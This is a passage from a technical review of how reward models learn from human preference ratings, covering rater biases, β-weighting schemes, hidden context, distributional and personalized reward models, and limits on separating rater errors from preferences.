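All three experiments are also limited because the walkers were fictional, so there was no true preference to recover. The model inferred roughly the same preferences from behaviour as people did, but people may be wrong about each other's preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for later work.

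Applying the method to RLHF would also take a lot of work. The researchers had to write each fault into the planner by hand, and they computed the answer by enumerating possible planners for a very small map. Writing a similar program to model how a tired contractor compares two essays would be far harder.

### Lowering β where raters can't judge well

The simpler approach requires only an estimate of how much to rely on a given judgment, not an account of how the rater thinks.

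There is some evidence of where raters misjudge text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected overall scores for answers and separate reports of ten types of error, then measured how much each type lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt counted for much less. These low weights may not be mistakes, because raters may care less about accuracy than researchers would like. But raters also reported more factual errors in answers that the researchers had paired with the wrong prompt, which doesn't make a statement any less true. This looks like an error of judgment, perhaps because raters who had decided that an answer was bad assumed that its facts were bad too.

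Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, observe that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to its correctness. They blame this largely on raters' limited knowledge and time and on their cognitive biases. Others have proposed asking raters only easy questions or giving them AI assistants, but Singhal and colleagues doubt that these remedies are practical at scale. They instead adjust the Bradley–Terry model according to how closely a rater's feedback is likely to match that rater's true preferences. Horter and colleagues describe this as changing β with the difficulty of the comparison, estimated from signals such as clicks and time spent or predicted by a model.

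Suppose raters can't easily check a medical claim, and only 55% of them choose the accurate answer over a false one. With β at 1, the fitted reward gap is only 0.20, so accuracy appears to matter very little. If the developer judges that β is 0.2 on such questions, the gap rises to 1.00. A low β also reduces each vote's influence early in training, as low trust in a rater does, so a network trained on easy and hard comparisons together learns more from the easy ones.

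Singhal and colleagues tested their adjustment in a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable. They found that, as intended, the resulting reward models gave factuality more weight than those from existing methods did. But this result is about the reward model, and Horter and colleagues point out that this line of work hasn't tested whether such adjustments reduce cognitive bias.

A β that depends only on the question can allow for raters who struggle, but it can't correct a majority that has been misled, because any positive β implies that most raters will choose the better answer. If 45% of raters, instead of 55%, choose the accurate medical answer, a β of 0.2 gives a gap of 1.00 in favour of the false one.

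### Judging the choice as well as the question

Horter and colleagues get around this limit by making β depend on which answer the rater chose. An AI judge estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = σ(k(θ − D))

θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. β therefore drops abruptly, from about 0.95 for a choice with a D of 0.3 to about 0.05 for one with a D of 0.5.

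Someone with statistical training might read about Linda and correctly answer that she is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller. Most people get this question wrong, so a method that considered only the question would discount the correct answer too. Horter and colleagues' method gives it a high β because the answer shows no sign of the bias.

The researchers tested this on CogBias, a set of about 30,000 multiple-choice tests for cognitive biases in language models. They paired the least biased option for each question, which they treated as the correct answer, with the most biased one. They constructed the preferences themselves rather than collecting them from human raters, giving each question three labels that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct answer.

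The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The researchers showed it both answers and asked which was more biased, and repeated this with the order reversed in case the order mattered. They then trained a reward model with the adjusted β values, trained a language model to score well on it, and tested the language model on 2,900 new questions.

The trained model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Accuracy fell to about 1.7% when β was fixed at any of four values between 0.1 and 1, or set at random. Only three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answers, but training rewards whichever answer scores higher, so these models learned to give the biased answer almost every time.

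Horter and colleagues also varied the proportion of biased labels:

| Correct labels to biased labels | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also improved a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, barely changed. On BRU, a much smaller set of only 21 bias questions, accuracy was 49.2% with the adjusted β and about 10% with a fixed one. The 8.3-point improvement over the untrained model could easily be chance with so few questions.

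### The three-to-one threshold

Horter and colleagues don't work out how much the two β values must differ for the correct answer to win, but it follows from their loss. Each label adds the standard Bradley–Terry penalty, with its own β. Let Δ be the correct answer's score minus the biased answer's score, let β₁ be the value for choosing the correct answer, and let β₂ be the value for choosing the biased one. With one correct label and three biased ones, the total penalty for the pair is

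−log σ(β₁Δ) − 3 log σ(−β₂Δ)

The slope of this total at Δ = 0 is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. The curve is convex, so the penalty is lowest at a positive Δ only if this slope is negative. The correct answer therefore gets the higher score only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. With five biased labels, β₁ would have to be more than five times β₂.

This explains why every fixed β failed. A fixed β makes β₁ and β₂ equal, and no single value can overcome a three-to-one majority. It also explains a result from BRU, where Horter and colleagues tried a version of the method that used only whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. Its accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β, while a version that used only the chosen answer reached 54.6%.

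With k at 30, the judge needs to lean only slightly in the right direction to pass the threshold. Suppose it gives a 52% probability that the biased answer is the more biased one and 48% that the correct answer is. The resulting β values are about 0.027 and 0.083, and their ratio is just over three. A slight lean in the wrong direction, however, makes the majority's error even stronger.

### How much depends on the judge

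The method's improvement closely tracked the judge's accuracy. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The overall figure of 67.6% is therefore an average across biases that the method almost eliminated and others that it barely reduced.

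A simplified version of the calculation above may explain why the outcome was nearly all-or-nothing. It assumes that the judge always sets β to 1 for the choice it approves and 0 for the other, and that the reward model learns a single rule for each type of bias. If the judge is right on a fraction p of questions, the total weight is p for the correct answers and 3(1 − p) for the biased ones. The correct answers outweigh the biased ones only if p is above 75%. Horter and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy was below 80% on every type of bias that showed almost no improvement, which fits this estimate well.

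They reached a more optimistic conclusion from a separate test, in which they added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. Even then, the helpful adjustments to β were larger on average than the harmful ones. But they only recalculated the β values here, and the threshold shows that a small average advantage may not outweigh three biased labels. The results for individual biases are better evidence, and they show that a poor judge leaves the error in place.

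It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed. With equal numbers of correct and biased labels, the ratings carry no information about which answer is right, so the rise from 47.9% to 82.7% must come from the judge, whose own accuracy on a separate set of pairs was 82.2%. With three biased labels to one correct label, most ratings favour the wrong answer, and the method has to overcome them. Training on the judge's verdicts alone would help show what the ratings add, but Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random β values and the untrained model. Real ratings presumably contain information that a judge lacks, so combining the two could work better than using either alone.

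The method also used some correct answers before the final test. The judge was systematically wrong about certain types of bias, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each of the 29 types, 580 in total, to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones on a validation set. They stress that they didn't train the judge on correct answers, and 580 examples is few compared with the size of the dataset. But to reverse the scores for one type of bias, a developer must know which type each comparison might involve. CogBias includes that information, unlike ordinary preference data.

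### A weighting scheme or a model of a rater?

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to 100%, but they generally don't once β depends on the choice itself. Suppose β is 0.9 for choosing the correct answer and 0.1 for choosing the biased one. With three biased labels to one correct label, the fitted gap is about 1.68 in favour of the correct answer. The formula then gives probabilities of σ(0.9 × 1.68), or 82%, for the correct choice and σ(−0.1 × 1.68), or 46%, for the biased one, which add up to 128%.

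Horter and colleagues' method is better understood as a way of weighting labels, although they present β as a measure of how rational a rater's choice is. The method can still produce a good reward model. Unlike Evans and colleagues' planner, however, it makes no coherent prediction about how often raters will choose each answer, so nobody can check it by comparing predicted choices with real ones.

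*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how to give each comparison a reliability and keep a proper probability model. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the idea also works with one. Each comparison gets a weight w, the chance that its label reports the true preference rather than the opposite, much like Crowd-BT's q for a rater. The probabilities of the two choices add up to one as long as w doesn't depend on which answer the rater chooses.

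Unlike a low β, a low w can represent a misled majority. Suppose 75% of raters choose the biased answer, and a developer believes that w is 0.2 for this comparison. The correct answer's share is then 0.2σ(Δ) + 0.8σ(−Δ). Setting this to 25% gives a Δ of about 2.40 in favour of the correct answer. Under this model, the three-to-one vote is strong evidence that the minority is right, and the model predicts the vote accurately. But the developer has to be confident that four labels in five are reversed. If the majority chose what they actually wanted, the model will learn the opposite.

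### The charge of paternalism

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated choices risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that people use mental shortcuts for good reasons, such as saving time, but that a language model shouldn't simply inherit those shortcuts and pass them on to users who trust its answers.

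This is a good answer for the Linda question, where the popular choice is a mistake in logic that most people would presumably want to correct. It is less convincing for the sunk cost fallacy, one of the biases in BRU, where people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. Someone who keeps going to an evening class they no longer enjoy may be falling for the fallacy, or may care about finishing what they start. The experiments can't show how well the judge handles such a case, because every question had an answer that the researchers treated as correct.

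## What can be done when the thing that shaped the ratings was never recorded?

The methods so far all use some record of what might have affected a rating, such as who cast the vote, how hard the question was or which bias it tends to provoke. But developers often have no record of things that can change a vote, such as the rater's income, tiredness or reading of the instructions. They can then train the reward model to show where raters disagree, ask for the missing context, or try to guess it from the rater's other votes.

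### A definition of hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an output a to a rater as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. It varies from one rating to the next. For any given z, the rater picks whichever output is worth more and flips a coin if they are equal. The chance of preferring a to b is therefore

P(a ≻ b) = average over z of O(a, b, z)

where O is 1 if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is smaller. This formula has no β because random slips also count as hidden context. The researchers describe four sources:

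| Source | What z stands for |
|---|---|
| Facts that the rater sees and the model doesn't | For example, the day or month of the rating |
| Several objectives | Whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one |
| People with different preferences | Who the rater is |
| Irrational or noisy decisions | The rater's momentary error in judging each output |

In the last case, z can be a separate random error for each output. If the errors are normally distributed, this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry.

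### Standard training counts wins

A standard reward model is not given the hidden context z, so it must give each output a single score, r(a), that combines all the contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each output any score.

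The reason lies in what happens when training reaches its best fit. At that point, for every output a,

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a ≻ b)

The left side is how often the model expects a to win in total, and the right side is how often it does win. The model can be wrong about individual pairs as long as these totals match. Raising r(a) increases a's expected wins against every rival, so an output that wins more often must end up with a higher score. (The researchers also allow a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

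Ideally, the scores would rank outputs by their average value across all contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they do if the noise that hidden context adds to each output's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, with an average of zero. Raters' momentary slips might satisfy this condition, but differences in taste usually won't, because people disagree far more about some outputs than others.

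### The grant example

The researchers imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they prefer, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else.

Suppose that seeing the information wastes the time of 80% of the students, who lose 1 point each, and helps the other 20%, the low-income students, who gain 10 points each. (These values are made up.) The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should show the information. But 80% of the comparisons favour the alternative, so the standard model scores the information about 1.39 below it. The votes and the score would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 points or only 0.01.

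Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. If option a is worth 0 to everyone, and option b is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, then b has the higher average, 1. If b is instead worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the rest, its average is −1, which is lower than a's. The votes split 50–50 in both cases, so any method that uses only the votes must rank a and b the same way in both, and will be wrong in at least one.

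Xing's example of unequal β showed that the standard ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that hidden context can cause the same error:

| Output | Value to raters | Average value | Average share of votes against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
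| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Output a beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but b ranks first because it beats c by 90% to 10%.

A different voting rule, such as Copeland's, would help here. Copeland's rule ranks outputs by how many other outputs they beat, which puts output a first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer could apply it using only the share of votes in each comparison. But it wouldn't help the low-income students, because the grant information still loses its comparison 80% to 20%.

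Borda count replaces the value of an output with its position among the alternatives. The researchers show that an output's Borda count is its average percentile across the raters' own rankings of all the outputs. A rater's top output therefore counts the same whether the rater slightly prefers it or badly needs it. They point out that ignoring the strength of preferences isn't always a flaw, since a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

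Asking for numerical scores would avoid the problem in principle, because ordinary regression on each output's true values recovers their average. But this would work only if people reported those values on a common scale, and the raters in the PEBS study used a 0-to-100 scale in very different ways.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60 raters rank three outputs a, b, c from best to worst, and 40 rank them b, c, a. If everyone votes honestly, b has the highest average share of votes at 70%, and a has 60%. If 21 of the 60 raters who rank a first pretend to prefer c to b, b's share falls to 59.5% and a comes first. Hired contractors probably have little reason to do this, and may not know how others are voting. An organised group of users could have both the motive and the information.

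### Giving each output a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model assigns each output a range of possible scores. The spread is supposed to show how much an output's value varies with the hidden context. It doesn't represent uncertainty from too little data, so it should remain even with unlimited votes.

One version gives each output a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). It predicts

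P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t. For each vote, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If a's mean is 1 point above b's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer a. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. A wide spread therefore works much like a low β for every comparison that involves the output, and it could equally reflect differences in taste or errors of judgment.

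The other version, called categorical, uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and gives each output a probability for every score on the list. The loss for a vote for a over b is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(i, j)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are scores on the list, and w is 1 if uᵢ is higher, ½ if they are equal and 0 if uᵢ is lower. This version can represent two opposed camps by putting half the probability on a high score and half on a low one, which a single bell curve can't do.

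To summarise how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, the researchers compute

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

Var(μ) is the variance of the mean scores across outputs, and σ² is the variance of the scores within one output. If Var(μ) is 3 and the average σ² is 1, then r² is 0.75, so differences between outputs account for three quarters of the variation in scores and hidden context accounts for the rest.

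Votes can reveal that people value an output differently, because a divisive output gets similar results against good and bad alternatives. The researchers tested this with artificial outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Those from 0.8 upwards were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal chance, so their average value was still their own number. The output at 0.9 therefore splits the vote 50–50 against both the output at 0.1 and the one at 0.7, which no single score per output could explain.

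The standard model's scores rose until just before 0.8 and then dropped, as the theorem predicts. The output at 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons on average, and the output at 0.9 wins 50%. Both distributional models correctly gave wide spreads to the outputs above 0.8.

### A test on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in the others. A reward model trained on both kinds together isn't given the rater's instruction, which is therefore hidden context.

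The bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.53 on the combined data, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone. The categorical version gave 0.41 on the combined data, compared with 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness. In both versions, the lower r² on the combined data showed that something was missing from it.

It is less clear how a developer would use r² in practice. An r² of 0.53 was the lowest of the three values for one version and the middle value for the other, so no fixed threshold separates good data from bad. Developers can see the drop only by comparing against models trained on one objective at a time, and the researchers had to know the hidden context already to train those models.

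The context was also better hidden than it would normally be. In the original dataset, most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers used the language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original rater, its labels matched the rater's 63% of the time.

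The researchers also tested whether the spreads could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one response was safe and the other harmful. Many of these prompts exploit the conflict between being helpful and being harmless, so a harmful response should get a wide spread of scores.

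A cautious developer can therefore rank responses by a low quantile of their scores. The researchers used the 1% quantile, the level that a response's score exceeds 99% of the time. For a bell curve, this is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. If a harmful response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, its 1% quantile is about −2.7. A safe response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1% quantile of about −0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

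| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
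| Categorical, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers ranked responses by the mean, so the benefit came entirely from using the low quantile. The best result, 13.4%, is 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. This is a large improvement for a loss of 2 percentage points in helpfulness. But the researchers only tested which response the reward models preferred. They didn't train a language model on the new scores, which might lead it to produce harmful responses that wrongly get a narrow spread.

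A low quantile also suits some kinds of hidden context better than others. It guards against responses that some raters consider very bad, which is what a developer wants to prevent jailbreaks. It wouldn't help in the grant example, where the information is worth −1 to most students and the alternative is worth 0, so a cautious chatbot would also leave the information out.

### Two draws for one rater

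The researchers define hidden context so that the same z applies to both outputs, because one rater judges both. But their loss functions treat the two scores as independent draws, as if a different rater had judged each output.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a is worth 1 to half the raters and 0 to the other half, and b is always worth 0.1 less than a to the same rater, so everyone prefers a. If we draw the scores independently, b scores 0.9 while a scores 0 a quarter of the time. The categorical model with the correct spreads would predict that only 75% prefer a, and the bell-curve model with the correct means and standard deviations would predict just 56%.

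Training will change the spreads to fit the votes better, but it may attribute the disagreement to the wrong output. For example, another output c might be worth 0.3 to everyone, while half the raters prefer a to c and the same half prefer b to c. A categorical model can match these votes perfectly by giving a a fixed score of 0.6, b a fixed score of 0.5, and c a score of 0 or 1 with equal chance. Its scores would then indicate disagreement about c, the only output on which all the raters agree, and a developer using a low quantile would avoid c.

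Votes on more outputs might correct the mistake. But the independence assumption will often be wrong, because answers to the same prompt often share a style or viewpoint, and a rater who likes one will tend to like another.

Distributional preference learning can still help a developer detect that context is missing. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) called detecting hidden context the method's main use. He suggested that developers who find a wide spread in the predicted scores should look at their data more carefully and try to represent more of the context. If the reward model is given the context, it can score both outputs under the same one, which removes the problem of independent draws.

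### Supplying the context

The most direct way to represent hidden context is to write it down. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues split preference modeling into identifying the context and then predicting which output someone in that context would prefer. The context can be a short text, such as a statement that the user is a doctor.

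They show that the total error in the reward gap is at most the sum of the errors from these two steps:

total error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(g)|

Here c is the true context, g is the guessed context, Δ is the true reward gap and Δ̂ is the model's estimate of it. Suppose the user is a doctor, for whom the true gap in favour of a technical answer is 2. The model's estimate is 1.5 when the context is correct and −1 when the context is wrongly guessed to be a user who isn't a doctor. The total error under the wrong guess is 3, of which 0.5 comes from underestimating doctors' preference for the technical answer and 2.5 from using the wrong context.

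A more detailed context makes the rater's preference easier to predict, but the context itself is harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context could state which answer the rater prefers. Predicting the preference would then be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as writing the ideal answer.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test whether reward models use context properly. In every example, the right choice depends on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the effect on the food industry. Each is better under a different criterion. GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset, and human checkers agreed with at least 95% of a small sample of its labels.

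The researchers also fine-tuned a small open reward model on data of this kind. Without any context, it was right 51.1% of the time, close to chance, as intended. With a one-sentence criterion, it was right 98.5% of the time, up from 86.7% before fine-tuning. With a description of the user's situation, it was right 96.2% of the time, up from 74.9%.

The context they were given had little effect on some models' choices. When the researchers told the models to prefer poor answers, the models' choices should have mostly reversed. But on votes from Chatbot Arena, the fine-tuned model's choices still matched the original voters' 51.8% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo's matched 39.3% of the time.

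The Chatbot Arena results also show how much accuracy depends on finding the right context. The fine-tuned model predicted 77.2% of the votes without context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, accuracy rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the voter had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. That last figure isn't a fair measure of prediction, because the context may reveal the vote. But the rise from 77.2% to 78.1% suggests that guessing an unknown voter's context from the prompt and answers alone adds very little.

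A few earlier votes from the same person can help more. Pitis and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo vote as each of them. It then tried to reconstruct each profile from some of the votes, and the fine-tuned model used the reconstruction to predict the user's other votes:

| Context given to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile reconstructed from 2 votes | 63.7% |
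| Profile reconstructed from 8 votes | 69.6% |
| Profile reconstructed from 32 votes | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

Thirty-two votes raised accuracy from 31.3% to 76.4% for one user, whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, but only from 53.0% to 60.5% for another. Real people may be harder to describe than these users, because GPT-4 Turbo both cast the votes and inferred the profiles from them. One advantage of a written profile is that a person can read and correct it.

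### Inferring a hidden variable for each rater

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, also use a rater's other votes, but represent the context as a list of numbers, z, instead of text. Their model predicts

P(a ≻ b | z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z))

so both scores depend on the same z. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a rater's votes and outputs a range of plausible values for z. A second network takes an output and a value of z and gives a score. The two networks train together to make the rater's votes as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps the encoder's estimates from straying too far from a common starting distribution. The only extra information that the method needs is which votes came from the same person.

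The researchers tested the method with simulated raters. In a dataset about pets, two types of rater agreed on the best and worst animals but not on the two in between. In another, each rater judged answers by either helpfulness or honesty, and in a third, by one of four qualities. These are the accuracies for models built on GPT-2:

| Test data | Standard | Distributional (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Hidden variable for each rater |
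|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two types of rater | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four types of rater | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

A distributional model can show that raters disagree about an answer, but it can't identify which view a particular rater holds. The new method can, at least when there are only a few types of rater. However, the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the researchers removed pairs on which all the raters agreed. Without those pairs, a model that gives everyone the same scores could hardly do better than chance on the two-type data. The improvement was also much smaller with four types than with two.

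The method worked fairly well with inconsistent raters. It still beat the other models when the researchers reversed a quarter of the votes that the encoder used. When they reversed half, the votes carried no information about the rater, and accuracy fell to that of the standard model. In a simulated control task, the researchers also let the method choose which questions to ask a new user. It then needed about half as many answers as it did with random questions to perform equally well.

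Comparisons don't fix the scale of the scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that the scale varied widely between values of z, which made it harder to train a system to serve different users. They solved this by replacing each score with the average probability that a rater with that z prefers the output to others in the data. This is again a Borda count, computed separately for each kind of rater. It works well if a chatbot can give each student a different answer, because the chatbot can show the grant information only to students who want it. If everyone must get the same answer, the scores still don't measure how much the low-income students need that information.

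### When the context also shapes the prompt

Inferring context is harder when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who tend to ask about specialised topics and also to prefer answers full of technical detail. The reward model may then learn that specialised questions should get technical answers, when the preference actually comes from the experts who ask them. Statisticians would call expertise a confounder here, because it affects both which answers a person sees and how that person rates them.

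The researchers studied this with the HH-RLHF data and the extra labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues added. They varied how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from half the time (chance level) to always. They then tested the models on mismatched cases, such as predicting how someone who cares only about helpfulness would rate answers to a prompt designed to provoke harm.

When the objective always matched the prompt in training, accuracy on mismatched cases fell to just below 55% for all three models tested. The models did well on matched cases, so a developer who tested them only on data like the training data wouldn't have noticed the problem.

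Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. A design that scored each objective separately, using a shared description of the answers, did better than one that added the objective to the input. The best design also trained a second network to guess the objective from the shared description, and adjusted the description to make those guesses less accurate. This discouraged the model from relying on the type of prompt. But even this design failed when there were no mismatched cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that developers need to change how they collect data, ideally by assigning prompts to raters at random.

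The researchers gave all three models each rater's objective, which developers usually don't know. Having to infer the objective from votes as well would presumably make the task even harder. The researchers suggest asking raters to explain their choices, or using information such as their past interactions.

### Can a better description of the outputs help?

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that giving the reward model a more detailed description of the outputs, instead of learning more about the raters, can make the raters' disagreement harder to fit.

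Suppose one third of raters rank three outputs, from best to worst, as a, b, c, another third as b, c, a, and the rest as c, a, b. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. These votes form a loop, which no single set of scores can match. Hidden context of this kind could explain the loops that Xing found in votes from Chatbot Arena.

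A crude description of the outputs may not distinguish a from c, in which case the reward model must give both the same score. This hides the loop but also loses the information about which one raters prefer. A more detailed description lets the model score them differently, but the model must then be fitted to preferences that form a loop.

Dong and colleagues prove that the reward model's avoidable error is the sum of the information lost by treating different outputs as the same and the misfit from forcing the remaining preferences into single scores. Under mild conditions, a more detailed description reduces their lower bound on the first term and raises the one on the second. In experiments on three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A hidden variable for each rater would handle the example above, because each third of the raters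 has its own consistent ranking.

### Predicting how the vote will split

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train a language model to read two answers and predict what share of a population would prefer the second, without scoring either answer. The model makes a separate prediction for each pair, so it can represent preference loops. It can also handle two outputs whose values rise and fall together, because it never draws separate scores for them.

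The training needs only one vote per pair of answers. The model predicts the share p of people who prefer the second answer, and its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater prefers the second answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of people prefer the second answer. Predicting 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, while predicting 100% gives only 0.70. The average reward is always highest at the true share, so training encourages the model to report disagreement instead of only naming the likely winner.

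For the same total number of votes, the researchers got better results from 50,000 prompts with one vote each than from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. They tested the trained models against shares estimated from ten votes per pair:

| Language model | Method | Mean squared error | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Untrained, with adjusted confidence | 0.084 | 80.7% |
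| Gemma-2-9B | Trained on single votes | 0.076 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Untrained, with adjusted confidence | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Trained on single votes | 0.089 | 85.8% |

The adjustment in the untrained rows is a simple correction that brings a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. Compared with this baseline, training clearly helped Qwen but only slightly reduced Gemma's error in predicting the shares. An error of 0.076 still means missing by about 28 percentage points, although some of that is chance variation in the ten votes.

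The votes came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which the researchers asked to answer as various invented people. The results therefore show that a model can learn to predict the disagreements of a simulated population. On PandaLM, a dataset with human labels, the trained Gemma model agreed with people 73.2% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did. That test measured whether the model picked the answer people preferred, not how well it predicted their disagreements.

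## Can ratings alone separate a rater's errors from a rater's preferences?

A model can predict perfectly how people will vote without showing which votes are mistakes. If 73% of raters choose the longer of two answers, they may find longer answers more useful, or they may be mistaking length for quality. The developer needs to know which, because the aim is to satisfy raters' preferences without copying their errors.

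### One behaviour, many explanations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This behaviour fits a student who wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work, which is how most of us would explain it, but it also fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

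Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner. A reward R gives a score to every action in every situation. A planner p turns any reward into a policy, which is a full description of what the person would do. The planner contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. The paper assumes the observer already knows π completely, so more data can't help.

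The next result is that every possible reward fits the person's behaviour. For any reward R, we can define a planner that ignores R and always outputs the person's policy π. This one-line proof means that an AI system with data only on the person's behaviour can't rule out any reward. Whatever the system does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. We can run any pair that fits to produce π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π:

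| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and outputs π | The person wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | The person never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything the person does is a mistake |

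Every sensible pair of planner and reward also has a reversed version that produces the same behaviour. The reward's sign is flipped, and the planner flips it back before planning, which lengthens the program by little more than two minus signs. The reversed solution in models of raters' trust is a special case.

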